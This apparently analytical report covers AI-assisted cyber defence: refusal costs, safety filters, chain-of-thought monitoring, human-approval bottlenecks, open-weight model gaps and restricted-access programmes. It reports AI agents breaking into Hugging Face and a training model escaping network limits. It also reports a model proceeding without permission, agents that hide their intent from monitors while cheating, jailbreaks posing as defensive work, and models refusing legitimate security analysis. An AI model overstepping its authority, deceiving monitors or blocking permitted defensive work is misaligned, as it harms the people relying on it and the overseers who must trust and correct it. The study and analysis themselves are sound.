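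In Scale AI's study, the models refused no log analysis requests. This may be because a student asking how to search a log gives the model nothing dangerous to read, whereas Hugging Face's logs were full of working attack commands. Newer models may also have stricter cyber safeguards than those of 2024. The 12.2% refusal rate is therefore a poor guide to what a security team would face during an attack today, and the rate for some tasks could be much higher.

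Scale AI had only assumed that attackers have fewer restrictions than defenders, but at Hugging Face the attacker actually did. This attacker was unusual, though, because few criminals could get GPT-5.6 Sol with its safeguards reduced, let alone a prototype that OpenAI never planned to release. Most would have to jailbreak a public model or use an open-weight one.

### Hours, days and the time lost in switching

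Hugging Face says that its analysis took hours instead of the usual days. In *The safety penalty* (2026), David Bianco of Talos, Cisco's threat research group, says that the switch to GLM-5.2 delayed the response. The two claims don't conflict, because Hugging Face is comparing AI with analysis by hand, and Bianco is comparing the actual response with one in which the first model had complied.

To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose the work would have taken four days by hand and took six hours with GLM-5.2, after the team had lost 12 hours to refusals and to setting up the new model. The whole job would then have taken 18 hours, much less than four days but three times as long as without the refusals. The real delay is unknown, because neither Bianco nor Hugging Face's disclosure gives its length.

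However long the delay was, it probably did little to prolong the break-in. According to the Hugging Face report quoted in Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), the team recovered some of the agents' logs while stopping the intrusion and used them for the reconstruction. So the refusals mostly slowed finding out what the agents had reached. That still matters, because an attacker can use a stolen password until someone replaces it.

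Hugging Face probably lost more time before it asked any model to analyse the logs, and a model that never refused wouldn't have prevented that delay. The agents were active for about four and a half days. Several of the company's security tools had produced warnings, but nobody connected them or raised their priority in time, according to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*. One of the company's first fixes was to make sure serious warnings reach staff within minutes on any day of the week.

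GLM-5.2 also seems to have been good enough, since the team used it to decipher most of the material that the agents had encrypted. *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model* (Forlini, 2026) cites a report that GLM-5.2 was on a par with GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, which would put it a little behind GPT-5.6 Sol and further behind the prototype. Running it locally also kept the attack data and the stolen credentials on the company's systems. A careful security team might have preferred a local model for that reason even if the hosted models had handled the requests.

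This suggests how to include refusals in the formula for the lag. When a model refuses a task, the defender falls back to the best model that will do it. The capability lost, G, is the gap between those two models on that task, and the time spent switching adds to the delay, D. For reading logs at Hugging Face, both G and D were probably small.

D could be much longer for a hospital. Hugging Face's business is hosting open-weight models, and it had the machines and staff to run one at short notice. A reader commenting on the company's disclosure asked whether a smaller business would need a very expensive server to do the same, and another replied that four "sparks", apparently Nvidia's small desktop AI computers, would be enough for GLM-5.2. Even if that's right, a hospital would have to buy the computers, set them up and approve the model before an attack, because it could hardly do so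 during one.

Rob T. Lee, writing for the security training organisation SANS, gives much the same advice. He co-wrote a post-mortem on the breach, and he recommends that security teams test an open-weight model before they need it. "An exception process is not a fallback", he warns. A hospital could ask a developer for fewer restrictions, but approval might come too late to help. (OpenAI added Hugging Face to its trusted access programme only after the attack.)

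Hugging Face wrote, "This is not an argument against safety measures on hosted models", and said it was sharing its experience with the developers concerned. Its chief executive, Clément Delangue, went further on social media, saying that all defenders need more powerful models without restrictions, especially open ones. He has an interest in that conclusion because his company's business depends on open models, but the practical advice to have a second model ready doesn't depend on his being right.

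### Sending security questions to an older model

A developer can send a question to an older model instead of answering in full or refusing. Anthropic's Fable 5 does this with cybersecurity questions, as CNA reported shortly after the breach. Towards AI's *Claude Fable 5 Arrived, Then the US Government Took It Offline* describes Fable as the same underlying model as Mythos 5, Anthropic's restricted system with strong cyber abilities, plus filters and fallbacks for several sensitive fields. Fable still has those abilities, but the routing keeps most users from applying them to security.

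Routing sends requests that would otherwise be refused to an older model, so defenders get weaker help instead of none. If the older model is four months behind the new one on security work, a defender who relies on it is four months behind an attacker with unrestricted access to the new model. An attacker who uses the public version and doesn't get around the routing also gets the older model, and so has no advantage.

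Routing also helps only if the older model will do the work. Hugging Face tried Opus models as well as Fable, and they still refused much of the analysis.

*Open Models, Open Harnesses, Open Security* (Ng, 2026) describes a routine security review of OpenWorker, an open-source AI assistant that Andrew Ng, a computer scientist and co-founder of Coursera, helped build. Ng asked two coding agents to do the review. OpenAI's agent, running GPT-5.6 Sol, mapped possible attacks and then stopped. Anthropic's agent, running Fable 5, tried to switch to a less capable model. Ng's team finished the review with two open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3.

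Ng writes that he can't think of any security benefit to refusing to help people find flaws in their own code. But OpenWorker's code is public, so an attacker could download it and make the same request. The agent had no reliable way to tell that this user had written the code.

His team made progress with the open-weight models, but it can't know what the stronger ones would have found. This matters more for finding vulnerabilities than for reading logs. An attacker with a better model may find a flaw that the defender's review missed.

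Some defenders stay with older models to avoid refusals. SC Media quotes Krell, a security professional at Suzu Labs, who still uses the weaker Claude Opus 4.6 because newer models increasingly block legitimate analysis of attack code. Ng says some security officers have also complained to him about refusals. These are individual accounts, mostly from people who favour looser restrictions, and they don't show how common the problem is.

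### Attackers who pose as defenders

Safeguards that block a hospital's defenders also block some of its attackers. In recent AI-assisted breaches, according to CNA, attackers tricked models by passing off their requests as legitimate defensive work. Anyone can type "I'm on the blue team", so a model that accepted the claim would also help attackers who made it. This makes the models' response to such claims in Scale AI's study look more reasonable, although ignoring an unverified claim would make more sense than counting it against the user.

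Campbell and colleagues want models to reason about the user's intent and to take authorisation from the surrounding system instead of the text of a request. The second idea seems more promising, because an attacker can fake intent. The content-based framework judges a request by how much it would contribute to an attack, how much damage could follow, how useful the answer is for defence, how often legitimate users need it and how technically complex it is. It does not rely on the user's stated purpose.

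Whether a model should answer a request depends on what share of the people making it are attackers, and on how much harm helping an attacker does compared with the good of helping a defender. Suppose 2 in every 100 are attackers, and helping one does as much harm as helping 30 defenders does good. Answering all 100 then brings 98 units of benefit and 60 of harm, so the model should answer. If helping an attacker did as much harm as helping 60 defenders does good, the harm would be 120 and the model should refuse everyone, even though 98% of them are honest. These numbers are invented, and a developer would have to guess the real ones.

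The benefit and harm of a refusal depend on what help people can get elsewhere. David Sacks, formerly the Trump administration's adviser on AI, argued after the breach that there was no reason to limit American models on tasks that Chinese models handle without issue. He is right that a refusal achieves little if an attacker can get the same help from GLM-5.2. But by the same reasoning, it does little harm to a defender who already has GLM-5.2 running. When the hosted model is much better than the open-weight one, a refusal withholds more from defenders and attackers alike.

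The remaining difference is preparation. Attackers choose when to attack and can set up their models beforehand, while a defender may discover the refusals during an emergency. Lukasz Olejnik, a technology consultant quoted by CNA, expects the defenders' disadvantage to widen as open-weight models improve. That seems right for defenders who use only hosted models. For those who can also run open-weight models, refusals matter less as those models improve.

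Defenders can also lose access to a model when its safeguards are weak. In June 2026 the US government used export controls to block distribution of Fable 5 and Mythos 5, after reports that someone had jailbroken Fable's cyber safeguards. Fable had been available for three days, and any security team that had started to rely on it lost the whole model, including capabilities unrelated to hacking.

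Bianco's essay makes the broadest case that refusals now do defenders more harm than good. He argues that leading models were once far enough ahead of open-weight ones to justify the friction, but that most of that gap has closed. He wants security teams to track how often their models refuse, and either keep a fallback or use a model that doesn't refuse at all. This is a vendor's view, since Cisco sells security products. He relies mainly on the Hugging Face case and Scale AI's study, and offers no measurements of his own.

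He also claims that attackers face none of this penalty. Yet he describes state-sponsored groups that moved to self-hosted models after developers banned them from the leading hosted ones. Losing that access hurt them in much the same way a refusal hurts a defender. His advice to measure refusals is still sound, because a security team that has tested its model on realistic attack data will know in advance which tasks the model won't do.

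All of these remedies depend on defenders being allowed to run open-weight models. In July 2026, Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* reported that the Trump administration was weighing a ban on open-source models. A hospital would obey such a ban and lose its fallback, but a criminal who had already downloaded GLM-5.2 could keep using it.

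## What oversight costs in money and speed

A model that will do a hospital's security work still needs monitoring. Software can do part of the monitoring, and people do the rest. The cost of automated checks is mostly computing, and it has fallen quickly. Human monitoring takes time, and the faster the AI works, the larger the share of the job spent waiting for people.

### Filters have become cheap

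Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers are separate, smaller models that read users' requests and Claude's answers and block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The first version cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%, according to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that the system required 23.7% more computing and raised the refusal rate on 5,000 real conversations by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 extra refusals. The increase in refusals was not statistically significant, according to Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* page.

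*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a much cheaper version. Its first stage is a probe, a simple formula applied to numbers that Claude already computes as it writes, so it takes almost no extra computing. The probe screens all traffic and passes about 5.5% of it to a stronger filter, which checks the answer together with the request. The whole system uses 3.5% as much computing as the old filters. If the old filters added 23.7% to the cost of running the model, the new ones add about 0.8%, close to Anthropic's estimate of roughly 1%.

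Anthropic also says that the refusal rate fell by 87%, from 0.38% to 0.05%, but those two figures come from different studies. When Cunningham and colleagues measured the earlier design themselves, they got 0.073%, so the real reduction may be closer to a third.

The refusal rate of 1 in 2,000 is an average over everything people ask Claude, and most of that has nothing to do with weapons. If 1 request in 100 came near the forbidden subjects, and all the refusals fell on those requests, the filter would block 5% of them. The 1 in 100 is invented, but Cunningham and colleagues did find that the probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than separate filter models did. A vaccine laboratory might well notice these refusals. A hospital's network defenders would notice only if the developer ran a similar filter against hacking, because many of their requests would then be close to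 what it blocks.

Filters can also hinder attackers who get around them, because a jailbreak may leave them with a considerably weaker model than defenders have. Cunningham and colleagues asked Claude Opus 4 graduate-level science questions using two jailbreaks that hide a request in fragments and disguise the answer. Its accuracy fell from 74.2% to 49% with one and 32.3% with the other. The researchers warn that attackers can probably find jailbreaks that reduce accuracy less. Attackers running an open-weight model have no filter to get around.

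### Defences a hospital could add itself

A hospital that runs an open-weight model has to supply its own safeguards. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When LLM Defenses Backfire*, compared 11 defences on six small open models. The results for one of them, Mistral-7B, show how much the side effects vary. All figures are percentages:

| Defence | Harmful requests answered | Everyday requests refused | Maths problems correct | Health questions correct |
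|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28.0 | 2.0 | 55 | 42 |
| PPL (rejects statistically odd text) | 27.5 | 43.3 | 55 | 42 |
| LlamaGuard (a second model checks the answer) | 25.5 | 2.0 | 55 | 14 |
| PriorityGoal (a prompt puts safety first) | 10.6 | 0.0 | 48 | 16 |
| Self-Defend (the model examines the request first) | 1.0 | 67.7 | 1 | 10 |
| SmoothLLM (the model answers several altered copies) | 27.5 | 3.5 | 44 | 41 |

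Self-Defend stopped nearly all the harmful answers but left one model close to useless. With the same defence, Llama-3.1-8B did as well as before on maths and refused only 4.4% of everyday requests, but its accuracy on health questions fell from 53% to 14%. A hospital would therefore have to test a defence on its own model and tasks before relying on it. With SmoothLLM, the Llama model took over five times as long to answer and used over five times as much energy.

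Zhang, Chen and colleagues say simple rules such as PPL are often the safest default for general assistants, because they preserve accuracy and cost little to run. This is hard to accept, because in their own tests PPL refused more than 40% of everyday requests on every model and blocked almost no additional harmful ones on most of them. However, the tests gave PPL and SmoothLLM little chance to show any benefit, since the harmful requests were plain questions and both methods target jailbreaks that contain strange strings of text.

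*Any-Depth Alignment* (Zhang, Estornell and colleagues, 2025) describes a cheaper check that works on a similar principle to Anthropic's probe. Chat models learn to refuse at the start of an answer, just after a marker that opens the assistant's turn. The method inserts that marker again partway through an answer, and a simple classifier reads the model's internal state at that point. If the state looks like that of a model writing something harmful, the system stops the answer. It stopped harmful answers almost every time, even when they were already 2,500 tokens long (a token is a word or part of one). On a Gemma model, it wrongly stopped 0% to 1.8% of answers on eight sets of harmless questions.

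Each check takes about 25 milliseconds regardless of the answer's length, the same time the model needs to write one token. A separate guard model has to read the whole text, which took nearly 500 milliseconds for 10,000 tokens. Checking an answer of that length every 100 tokens takes 100 checks, which add about 2.5 seconds, or 1%, to roughly 250 seconds of writing. A guard model that reread everything each time would average about 250 milliseconds a check and add 25 seconds, or 10%.

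This method works only where a trustworthy operator runs the model, because anyone else running it can switch the check off. It would add about 1% to the running time of the hospital's AI and nothing to the attacker's. It might help most if an intruder tricked the hospital's AI into doing damage. The researchers suggest running the check just before an AI agent acts, but they haven't tested that.

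### Paying for readable reasoning

A filter for dangerous content may miss an AI that skips a test and reports success. Another model can often catch this by reading the AI's chain of thought. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) introduces the term "monitorability tax" for the extra cost of running a model whose reasoning is easier to monitor.

OpenAI trained a family of models with a hundredfold range of pretraining compute, ran each at several levels of reasoning effort, and compared models that scored equally well on science, maths and programming. A small model that reasoned at length was generally easier to monitor than a large one that reasoned briefly. This may be because a larger model does more computing for every token it writes, so more of its thinking can happen without appearing in the text. An operator can switch to the smaller model and let it think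 for longer, but this takes more computing and loses a little capability. OpenAI did not consider how long the answers take, which would matter more than the computing bill to a security team in the middle of an attack.

*CoT Monitoring*, an earlier OpenAI paper, uses the same name differently, for the improvement a developer gives up by not training hard on the chain of thought. The researchers rewarded agents for reasoning that a monitor approved of. A little of this training made the agents more capable and better behaved, but too much taught them to hide their intentions while they went on cheating. A reckless developer who trains hard anyway doesn't clearly gain much, since the agent still cheats and is harder to catch.

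Even a good monitor leaves work for people. *Monitoring Monitorability* (Guan, Wang and colleagues), the full paper behind OpenAI's 2025 summary, scores a monitor by multiplying the share of misbehaviour it catches by the share of honest behaviour it correctly clears. Random guessing scores 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. A monitor that gets 99% of both right scores a nearly perfect 0.98 but still raises a false alarm on 1 in every 100 honest actions. Someone has to review those alarms unless the AI stops each time.

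### How waiting limits the speed-up

Suppose a job takes one day when people do all of it. Let h be the share of that day spent on decisions that people keep for themselves, and let s be how many times faster the AI does everything else. The job now takes h + (1 − h)/s days, so

speed-up = 1/(h + (1 − h)/s)

This is Amdahl's law, which engineers use to work out how much a faster component speeds up a whole computer. With s = 50 and h = 5%, the defender's job takes 0.05 + 0.95/50 = 0.069 days, a speed-up of about 14.5. The human steps take up almost three-quarters of that time. An attacker whose AI is just as fast but doesn't wait for people gets the full 50-fold speed-up.

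Faster AI helps little from there. Doubling s to 100 raises the speed-up only to 16.8, and no AI can raise it past 1/h = 20. Halving h to 2.5% with the same AI raises the speed-up to 22.5. A security team that wants to respond faster would do better to examine its approval process than to wait for the next model.

Approval alone can take most of a day. Imagine that a defensive AI handles 17,000 events, about as many as Hugging Face had to analyse, and that 1% of them need a human decision. The monitor with 99% accuracy would produce about that many through false alarms alone. That makes 170 decisions, and at five minutes each they take 850 minutes, or about 14 hours, for one person who never takes a break. (Hugging Face's own analysis consisted mostly of reading, which needs far fewer approvals.)

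Three people could finish in under five hours if the decisions were independent, but they often aren't, because what to do about the second server may depend on what turned up on the first. The five-minute figure also excludes the time before anyone picks up the request. If the AI asks at three in the morning and the only person who can answer starts at eight, the decision takes five hours and five minutes.

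### When output doubled and review didn't

Nobody has measured this bottleneck in a hospital under attack, but software companies have a similar problem. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a company whose technology chief told staff in June 2025 to use AI to double their output within a year. The study followed 802 developers and 196,212 proposed code changes from January 2024 to April 2026.

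Output per developer rose from 21.2 to 44.3 changes a month. Total changes grew 3.1 times while the number of reviewers grew only 1.5 times, so each reviewer's load roughly doubled.

| Share of code changes | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| At least one human review | 89% | 68% |
| Human review with a written comment | 39% | 21% |
| Automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

The share that people approved without comment stayed at about half. By these figures, people commented on roughly 1.7 times as many changes as before, not much more than the growth in the number of reviewers. Each person's capacity for careful reading seems to have stayed about the same, and most of the extra work was approved without comment or got no human review. He and colleagues conclude that the company kept pace by routing work around human reviewers. Changes written with AI also took about 20% longer from first human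 review to completion than comparable changes, even though the company had begun to approve some of them automatically.

This didn't visibly damage the code. Developers reversed changes no more often than before, and AI-written changes weren't followed by unusual numbers of fixes. But He and colleagues point out that these measures miss security incidents and defects that appear later, which a hospital would worry about most. The company is also a favourable case, with no limit on AI spending and many new projects. Developers chose when to start using AI, and the researchers' more cautious estimate is that it multiplied output by 1.46.

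A second dataset gives weaker evidence of the same pattern. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examines public code from 224 organisations that work on AI. People other than the author reviewed about 80% of changes with no sign of AI use, and the rate for AI-assisted changes was typically 8.1 percentage points lower. That gap disappears when the analysis adjusts for who contributed the changes. Human review fell most among "fleet operators", apparently people who run many AI agents at once. Less than 30% of their changes now get human review, but the rate was already only about 50% in early 2024, before such agents were in use, so AI can't explain all of the difference.

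Under pressure, organisations may reduce h, which removes much of the delay but also some of the oversight that made the system trustworthy. A hospital that lets a tired analyst click "approve" 170 times still has the delay but gets little protection from the review.

### What a team can approve in advance

He and his colleagues advise companies to decide beforehand which changes can go through without human review. For defence, the sensible candidates are actions that are easy to undo and affect little if they are wrong.

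Suppose an AI disconnects laptops it believes an intruder controls, and it is wrong one time in 20. If each mistake wastes an hour of a staff member's time, staff lose an average of three minutes per laptop. Having a person make each decision would take five minutes, and the intruder could do more damage in the meantime. Now suppose the same AI proposes shutting down the server that holds patient records, where a mistake would waste 200 hours of staff time and might harm patients. The average loss would be ten hours of staff time, plus any harm to patients, so it is worth having a person spend five minutes on the decision. These numbers are invented, and the example assumes that the person would catch every mistake.

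Reading logs, scanning the hospital's own code and testing a patch on a copy of a server would easily pass this test. Installing the patch on a live machine might pass if the hospital can reverse it within minutes. Deleting files mostly wouldn't pass. Anything that touches another organisation's computers needs a person's approval because of the legal limits on defenders.

Attackers can also exploit standing permission. An intruder who learns that the AI disconnects any suspicious laptop could make every laptop on a ward look suspicious. A cap would limit the damage, for example by letting the AI disconnect only five machines an hour before it has to ask.

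### Whether attackers wait too

The formula also applies to attackers. A criminal gang may want a person to choose the victims, judge what the stolen data is worth and negotiate the ransom. If those tasks took up 5% of the original work, the gang's speed-up would also be 14.5, and oversight would not put the hospital at a disadvantage.

The attacker's h is probably smaller during the attack. A gang can choose its victims the week before and negotiate after it has the data, so neither decision slows the break-in. Its mistakes also do it less harm. If its AI crashes a server, the gang loses one victim out of many, but a defender's AI that crashes one cuts off a ward. With h at 1%, the gang's speed-up would be about 34, more than twice the hospital's.

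Spies who want to stay hidden for months have more reason to check each step, because one easily noticed mistake could expose the whole operation. An AI acting without its operators' approval is at the other extreme, since it doesn't wait for anyone to review its steps. The agents that broke into Hugging Face seem to have operated in nearly this way.

A hospital can make some of its decisions before an attack, as the gang does. If advance approval cut the hospital's h from 5% to 1%, its speed-up would also rise to about 34, though somebody would still have to be awake to answer the remaining 1%.

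## Release delays, restricted access and the developers' head start

Approval steps slow down a defender who already has a capable model. The lag also depends on how long the defender waits for that model (the delay D in the lag formula) and how far the attacker's model trails it (the head start H). Published figures from 2026 allow rough estimates of both.

### How far open-weight models trail

Few attackers can steal a leading developer's model, but anyone can download an open-weight one. The gap between the best open-weight model and the best closed model, which stays on its developer's servers, is therefore a reasonable estimate of H.

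Researchers measure how far open-weight models trail closed ones by looking up when closed models first reached the same score. In May 2026, Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, estimated that the best open-weight models had trailed by an average of four months since January, or 8 points on its Capabilities Index, which combines many tests. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* also lists an October 2025 estimate of about three months.

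*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), covers only hacking. It reports July 2026 results for GLM-5.2, the open-weight model that Hugging Face used to investigate its breach. On 70 short tasks, such as finding a vulnerability or reverse-engineering a program, GLM-5.2 did about as well as models released four months before it. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, it got as far as a model released almost seven months before it. AISI considers the second result weaker evidence because it comes from a smaller set of tests. A model's progress through the network also doesn't show whether it stalled because it lacked hacking skill or because it couldn't sustain a long plan.

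Two newer estimates fall fairly close to AISI's, one on either side. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry used Epoch AI's index of hacking ability in October 2026. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) counted, as of 3 December, how many days open-weight models took to reach earlier frontier scores.

| Source | What it measures | Open-weight model | Months behind (estimate) |
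|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, May | General capability | Average of the best models | 4 |
| AISI, July | Short hacking tasks | GLM-5.2 | 4 |
| AISI, July | Simulated network attack | GLM-5.2 | Almost 7 |
| Barry, October | Hacking ability | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 |
| Raschka, December | General capability | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 3.1 (93 days) |
| Raschka, December | General capability | Amazon Ergo | 5.8 (177 days) |

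AISI measured a gap of 6 to 10 months through most of 2025, so open-weight models have been catching up on its tests. Barry's higher figure comes from a different index, so it doesn't show that the gap has widened again.

The gap may be larger for the hardest attacks. AISI warns that its result doesn't predict how quickly open-weight models will match Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, two closed models that made unusually large jumps in April 2026. In a later test by AISI and its American counterpart, reported by The Decoder, Kimi K3 beat GLM-5.2 but trailed the leading US models by a wide margin.

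*php2shell*, a blog post by the security company Hacktron, gives an example involving two critical flaws in PHP, a programming language that runs a large share of the world's websites. Hacktron gave five models a working exploit and asked them to adapt it to a different website. Claude Mythos 5.1 succeeded in about three and a half hours and GPT-5.6 Sol in just over six. GLM-5.3, an open-weight model, got partway but hadn't broken into the target after more than 20 hours. The other two models, also open-weight, failed at the first step.

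The difference was much smaller in another test. According to Mediafax's *Modelele AI chinezești aproape gratuite rivalizează cu cele americane de top*, a Romanian report on a WIRED article, the evaluation company Vals had models try to break into simulated company networks. A restricted OpenAI model met about 81% of the objectives, and a DeepSeek model that anyone can download met 73%. The difference was wider in the harder of the two scenarios, where OpenAI's model met 27 of 31 objectives and DeepSeek's met 21. An attempt cost $2 to $3 with DeepSeek's model and $17 to $46 with OpenAI's, so an attacker could make several attempts with DeepSeek's for the price of one with OpenAI's.

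For a defender, the best working estimate of H is probably 4 to 7 months. It is based on a handful of models and could be too short for the hardest attacks and too long for easy ones.

### Pauses in training

A developer that stops training to improve its safeguards lets its rivals catch up, which reduces H. OpenAI did this twice in 2026. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on the latest models the company intended to release. OpenAI's largest planned training run was still on hold then. The company cited its agents' attack on Hugging Face and early signs that its next model, Astra, might have critical hacking abilities. Anthropic said the same month that it had paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks.

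OpenAI's second pause began after 20 September, when a research model in training got past network restrictions and reached a public chatbot. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that monitoring raised an alert after 15 minutes and that the run stopped about two and a half hours later. OpenAI then halted training, evaluation and any use of tools by its most capable models.

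OpenAI resumed training on 1 October with internet access restricted, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

The two OpenAI pauses lasted 25 days in total. If OpenAI lost a full day of progress for each day of pause while rivals kept going, its head start shrank by about 0.8 months. This crude estimate could be too high, because other work continued during the pauses, or too low, because OpenAI also had to move many projects into more secure environments before they could restart. OpenAI writes that the new security standards brought "great cost and delays to frontier research" but doesn't give a figure in months.

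OpenAI's expanded monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing as the activity it monitors, far more than the roughly 1% that Anthropic estimates for its filters. OpenAI's system does more work because it also investigates what agents do with their tools. A reckless developer that skipped this monitoring would save the computing but would be less likely to notice an agent breaking into another company.

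The second pause helped other defenders somewhat. OpenAI used it to have teams of agents try to break out of their restricted environments. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), the agents found a serious flaw in Brotli, a data compression tool that a lot of web software uses. Brotli's developers had fixed the cause in their source code in February without knowing it was a security problem, but they didn't release a new version until OpenAI told them about the flaw.

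### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 but cancelled the release in late September. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that the model had become better at complex tasks and less likely to give up halfway. It also reports that the model sometimes carried on without asking permission, used outside tools when this could be unsafe, and was less reliable than its predecessor in explaining its actions.

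OpenAI's decision to hold back a more capable model can be seen as a straightforward alignment tax, since a reckless developer would have released it. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) quotes OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, describing it in similar terms: "For anything regarding safety and alignment, there's a trade-off". Here the trade-off was between a model that pushes through obstacles and one that stops when it reaches the limits of its task.

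Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* says that OpenAI kept the same base model and planned further training to reward the right behaviour. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, nearly two months after the cancellation, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). GPT-6.1 had been due in October, so customers waited 17 to 47 days longer than planned, depending on the intended launch date. Assuming that GPT-6.2 is at least as capable as GPT-6.1 was, the alignment tax was a delay of roughly 0.6 to 1.5 months.

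The other interpretation is that there was little worth releasing. If a hospital asked the model to patch one server and it also changed the settings on three others without mentioning it, the security team would have to check everything it did, which could take longer than doing the job by hand. The model would be much less useful to the hospital, whatever its benchmark score, so the hospital would lose little by waiting.

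OpenAI's earlier results offer some support for this view. In *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI describes a test that gives a model a difficult or impossible task and records whether it goes beyond the authorised target. GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without its usual safeguards, and the more capable GPT-6 Astra did so 0% of the time. So a developer can improve capability and obedience together. But OpenAI ran this test itself, and Mint reports that AISI found GPT-6 Astra more likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to carry out unauthorised supply-chain attacks in simulations.

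Both interpretations seem right, but for different users. Like cheating, overstepping hurts attackers less than defenders, and a criminal would welcome a model that keeps going and uses whatever tools it can find. GPT-6.1 would probably have been worth more to attackers than to defenders, so holding it back may have set defenders back less than the length of the delay suggests.

### Giving defenders the model first

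Restricting access makes most defenders wait for a model that already exists, but it can make the lag negative for the defenders who do get access.

If everyone gets a strong hacking model on the same day, an attacker who jailbreaks it is roughly level with a defender such as a hospital. If the developer instead gives the model only to vetted defenders, and the attacker's next best option is a hypothetical three months behind, those defenders have a lag of −3 months, meaning a head start. They can use that time to find and fix flaws before attackers have a model that could find them.

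Anthropic judged Mythos Preview too dangerous to release publicly because nobody had safeguards strong enough to prevent misuse. In April 2026 it instead gave the model to about 50 organisations through a programme called Project Glasswing. Launch partners included Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, according to mythos.one. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced about 150 more organisations in June, from more than 15 countries and from industries such as power, water and healthcare. Each had to meet Anthropic's security requirements.

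Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the partners found more than 10,000 serious vulnerabilities in about the first month. Mozilla fixed 271 in one version of Firefox, over ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with an older Claude model. A study described in Mediafax's report compared 13 large US partners with 267 Chinese technology firms, which can't join, and found that the partners disclosed about 120% more flaws. The gain was only about 40% when the partners were compared with 26 large firms outside China, which is probably the fairer comparison. Anthropic also chose the partners, so they may have differed from other firms to begin with.

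Finding flaws helps only if somebody fixes them before attackers discover them too. Anthropic scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects, many of which depend on volunteers. By 22 May it had reported 530 serious flaws to the maintainers, who had patched 75 of them. Some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down because they needed more time.

Confirmed fixes were still rare in November. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026) describes an analysis by Patrick Garrity of VulnCheck. Garrity could confirm public fixes for only 217 of the 37,966 possible flaws that Anthropic said it had found. That is about 0.6%, but the figure is low partly because most of the findings had not yet been checked. About 4% of the 5,276 flaws that Anthropic's public register listed as real and distinct had a fix.

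The register also seems to leave out much of what partners fixed in their own code, since Mozilla's 271 fixes alone outnumber the 217 it lists. The programme has worked best where the organisation that found a flaw could also repair it. Maintainers who receive reports from outside have to work out which ones are valid. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used tool cURL, examined 34 of the 45 reports he got and found that 19 weren't vulnerabilities.

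Garrity's analysis came seven months after Glasswing began, the top of the range for H. If open-weight models catch up with Mythos Preview as quickly as they caught up with earlier models, the time to fix those first discoveries is nearly over. Anthropic expected more time. It estimated in June that many other companies would have similar models within 6 to 12 months, so December 2026 at the earliest.

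OpenAI's equivalent, Daybreak, has different levels of access. The Blue level offers GPT-5.6 Sol with safeguards adjusted for authorised security work, according to Morris in *Daybreak Blue and Red Give Defenders New Access to Frontier AI*. The Red level offers specialised models for riskier research, such as writing exploits. In *Part 1 OpenAI Daybreak Explained*, jakubfras writes that individuals can also verify their identity to get fewer refusals.

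OpenAI's *Daybreak* reports 1,885 findings across 65 open-source projects, 661 patches and 458 patches accepted by maintainers. About a quarter of the findings led to an accepted fix, a much higher rate than in Anthropic's register. This may be partly because OpenAI and its partner Trail of Bits check the findings and write patches before sending them to the maintainers. But the figures are OpenAI's own, and neither company's programme covers a random sample of software. A researcher in Daybreak found the PHP flaws that Hacktron tested and worked with PHP's maintainers to patch them.

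### Who is left out

Critics mainly complain that these programmes protect organisations that were already well protected. Anthropic's partners are mostly large companies and operators of important infrastructure. Anthropic thinks hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers will probably need this kind of access. Even if only 200,000 need it, Glasswing's participants, who number about 200, would be 0.1% of them.

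OpenAI's *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* (2026) acknowledges that too many defenders lack access to frontier models. The company's answer is to let security companies such as CrowdStrike, IBM and Accenture use the models on behalf of customers, who get the results but no direct access to the models. That could suit a hospital with no security experts of its own, but the hospital would have to hire one of these companies and couldn't use the model directly in an emergency.

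Money is a smaller obstacle than it was. *OpenAI Commits $1B to Put Daybreak AI in Defenders' Hands* (Mboizi, 2026) reports that in September OpenAI committed $1 billion in subsidised access, training and support, to be used over six months. Local governments, community banks, non-profits and open-source maintainers can register their interest, but this doesn't guarantee them a place. A small bank may also need help for longer than six months.

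Outside the United States, a hospital in a country that neither company has reached cannot get access, and Chinese firms are excluded altogether. Even a defender who has been admitted can lose access if the US government suspends a model, as it did in June with Fable 5 and Mythos 5.

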